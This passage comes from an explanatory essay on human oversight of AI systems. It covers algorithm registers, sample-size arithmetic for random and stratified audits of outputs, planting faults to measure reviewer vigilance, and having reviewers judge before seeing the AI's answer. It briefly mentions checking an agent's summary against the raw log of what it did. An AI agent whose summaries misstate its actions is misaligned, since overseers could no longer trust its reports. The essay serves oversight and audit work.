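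Some evidence suggests that registers improve oversight. Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Watchdogs found the information of limited use. But registering a system made officials consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". In Britain, Amnesty International used register entries when it investigated police algorithms, so even incomplete registers can help outsiders who know what to look for.

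### How many outputs to audit

Once an organization knows a system exists, it can check a random sample of the system's outputs. Unlike complaints or automatic flags, this gives every output the same chance of review, including ones nobody suspects.

The required sample size follows from the chance of seeing no faults at all. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a randomly chosen output has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all *n* outputs in a sample are sound is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, an auditor needs that figure to be no more than 5%:

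0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 outputs. This assumes that the auditor recognizes every fault. If they recognize only 60%, each output has a 0.6% chance of revealing a fault (0.01 × 0.6), and the sample has to be larger:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.994 ≈ 497.8

That means 498 outputs. Low vigilance and rare faults both increase the work:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Auditor recognizes every fault | Recognizes 60% | Recognizes 30% |
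|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 9,985 |

The required sample size hardly changes once the total number of outputs is large. An auditor needs 299 outputs whether the system produces 100,000 a year or 10 million. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours, or 83 hours for the sample of 498. Random audits therefore take little time for large background systems that keep records. They are harder to justify for private chats, because users may not want a stranger to read their conversations.

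Very high error rates take far fewer checks to find. In Michigan, about two-thirds of the fraud accusations that the state reviewed or estimated were wrong. If that rate applied to all the accusations, a random sample of three would have had about a 96% chance of including a wrong one. The agency might have dismissed a single error as bad luck, but a sample of 30 would probably have contained about 20 errors.

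If an auditor who recognizes every fault finds none in 299 outputs, the fault rate is probably below 1%. Even so, a system that makes a million decisions a year could make thousands of errors.

The calculation assumes that each output in the sample has the same chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Random selection from a large set of outputs ensures this, even if the faults are clustered. But suppose an auditor takes 299 files from one Tuesday because they are easy to collect. If a fault affected only Wednesday's files, the audit could not find it.

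The auditor's misses also need to be independent of one another. An auditor who recognizes 60% of faults overall might catch every arithmetic error and never notice a biased score. A larger sample would then reveal more arithmetic errors but no bias. Similarly, no number of checks against patients' costs would have exposed the bias in the US health-risk algorithm.

A simple random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a small group. If 1% of job applicants are deaf and interview software misjudges 20% of them but nobody else, only 0.2% of all scores are wrong. An auditor would need 1,497 randomly chosen scores for a 95% chance of including a wrong one. A sample of 299 would contain about three deaf applicants and have only a 45% chance of including a wrong score.

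A stratified sample solves this problem by selecting separately from each group. The auditor would need only 14 deaf applicants:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4

To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor would then have to weight each group's result by its share of all applicants. The method works only if someone suspects that a particular group is affected and has data on who belongs to it. The technician in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example could come to suspect this by noticing that one group's scores had fallen. Detecting bias that doesn't show in any single score requires a larger comparison between groups.

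Agents also need a check that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, which is to compare an agent's summary with the raw log of what it did. At Allianz, for example, an auditor could compare the audit agent's summaries of randomly chosen food-spoilage claims with the original weather records.

The quality of an audit depends on the people who do it. When state auditors rechecked New York City's reviews of hiring software, they looked at the same companies but found many more potential violations, so the difference came from how each group checked and what it counted as a problem.

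### Planting faults to measure vigilance

An organization can measure its reviewers' vigilance by planting known faults in the material they review and counting how many they catch. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons and other threats onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same test for reviewers of AI agents, and suggest that a reviewer who misses planted faults should get a break, different work or more training.

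Planting faults can reveal problems that ordinary records don't show. Anthropic's planted commands showed that most testers would approve a dangerous Claude Code request. The tool's high approval rate could not have shown this alone, because it could also have meant that nearly all requests were safe.

A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of reviewers' vigilance. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their measured vigilance is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

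Planted faults might also improve vigilance, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. If 1% of outputs have real faults, adding one planted fault per 100 outputs would double the number that reviewers see. Feedback could help too. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

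The measurement fails if reviewers learn to recognize the planted faults. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults because the same few examples keep appearing, but only 40% of real ones. If 1% of outputs are faulty, an auditor would need to check 748 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. An auditor who relied on the 80% figure would check only 373 and have a 78% chance. An expert could detect this problem by rechecking a random sample of the outputs that reviewers had passed and counting the real faults they had missed.

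Reviewers may also start to reject anything unusual if their employer judges them only on planted faults, so the employer needs to count false alarms too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results for other purposes. The organization must also remove each planted fault before it affects anyone. The method therefore suits staff who review claims or agents' commands, but not a chatbot's customers, since a company could not reasonably give them false medical advice to test whether they notice.

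### Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. For example, a loan officer would have to enter "approve" or "refuse" before seeing the score, so that the officer's thinking doesn't start from the AI's answer.

In an influential 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. One asked people to decide for themselves first, and another let them choose whether to see the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

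People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still give up a right answer. Everyone in He and colleagues' loan experiment decided first, yet users of the GPT-4 chatbot gave up most of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Because no group saw the advice first, the experiment can't show whether deciding first helped people keep more of their right answers.

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that people received after seeing the AI's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth received no prompt.

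People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those prompted to consider a failed step accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. The prompts did not make the tasks feel significantly more demanding. People rated the failed-step prompt as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to what worked.

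A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this result. It found that the assumptions prompt cut the odds of an accurate assessment by 55% compared with no prompt. However, the adjusted model reverses the order of all four groups, and it makes the tasks with errors look easier even though people were less accurate on them. Ghosh and colleagues may have accidentally modelled inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, in which case the second analysis would support the assumptions prompt. Until someone checks this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

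A reviewer's first judgment is useful even if the reviewer later abandons it, because an organization needs a record of both that judgment and the final decision to work out how often reviewers gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The method requires a reviewer who can make the judgment alone, so it can't help with a background system whose outputs nobody reads, or with a chatbot user who asked because they had no idea of the answer.

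Judging every case twice also takes time, and reviewers who resent the extra step may enter anything to get past it. An organization could require a first judgment only when an error would be severe or hard to undo. It should add some randomly chosen routine cases. Otherwise, reviewers might assume that a case is safe if it doesn't require a first judgment, much as some clinicians took a missing AI score to mean the patient was well.
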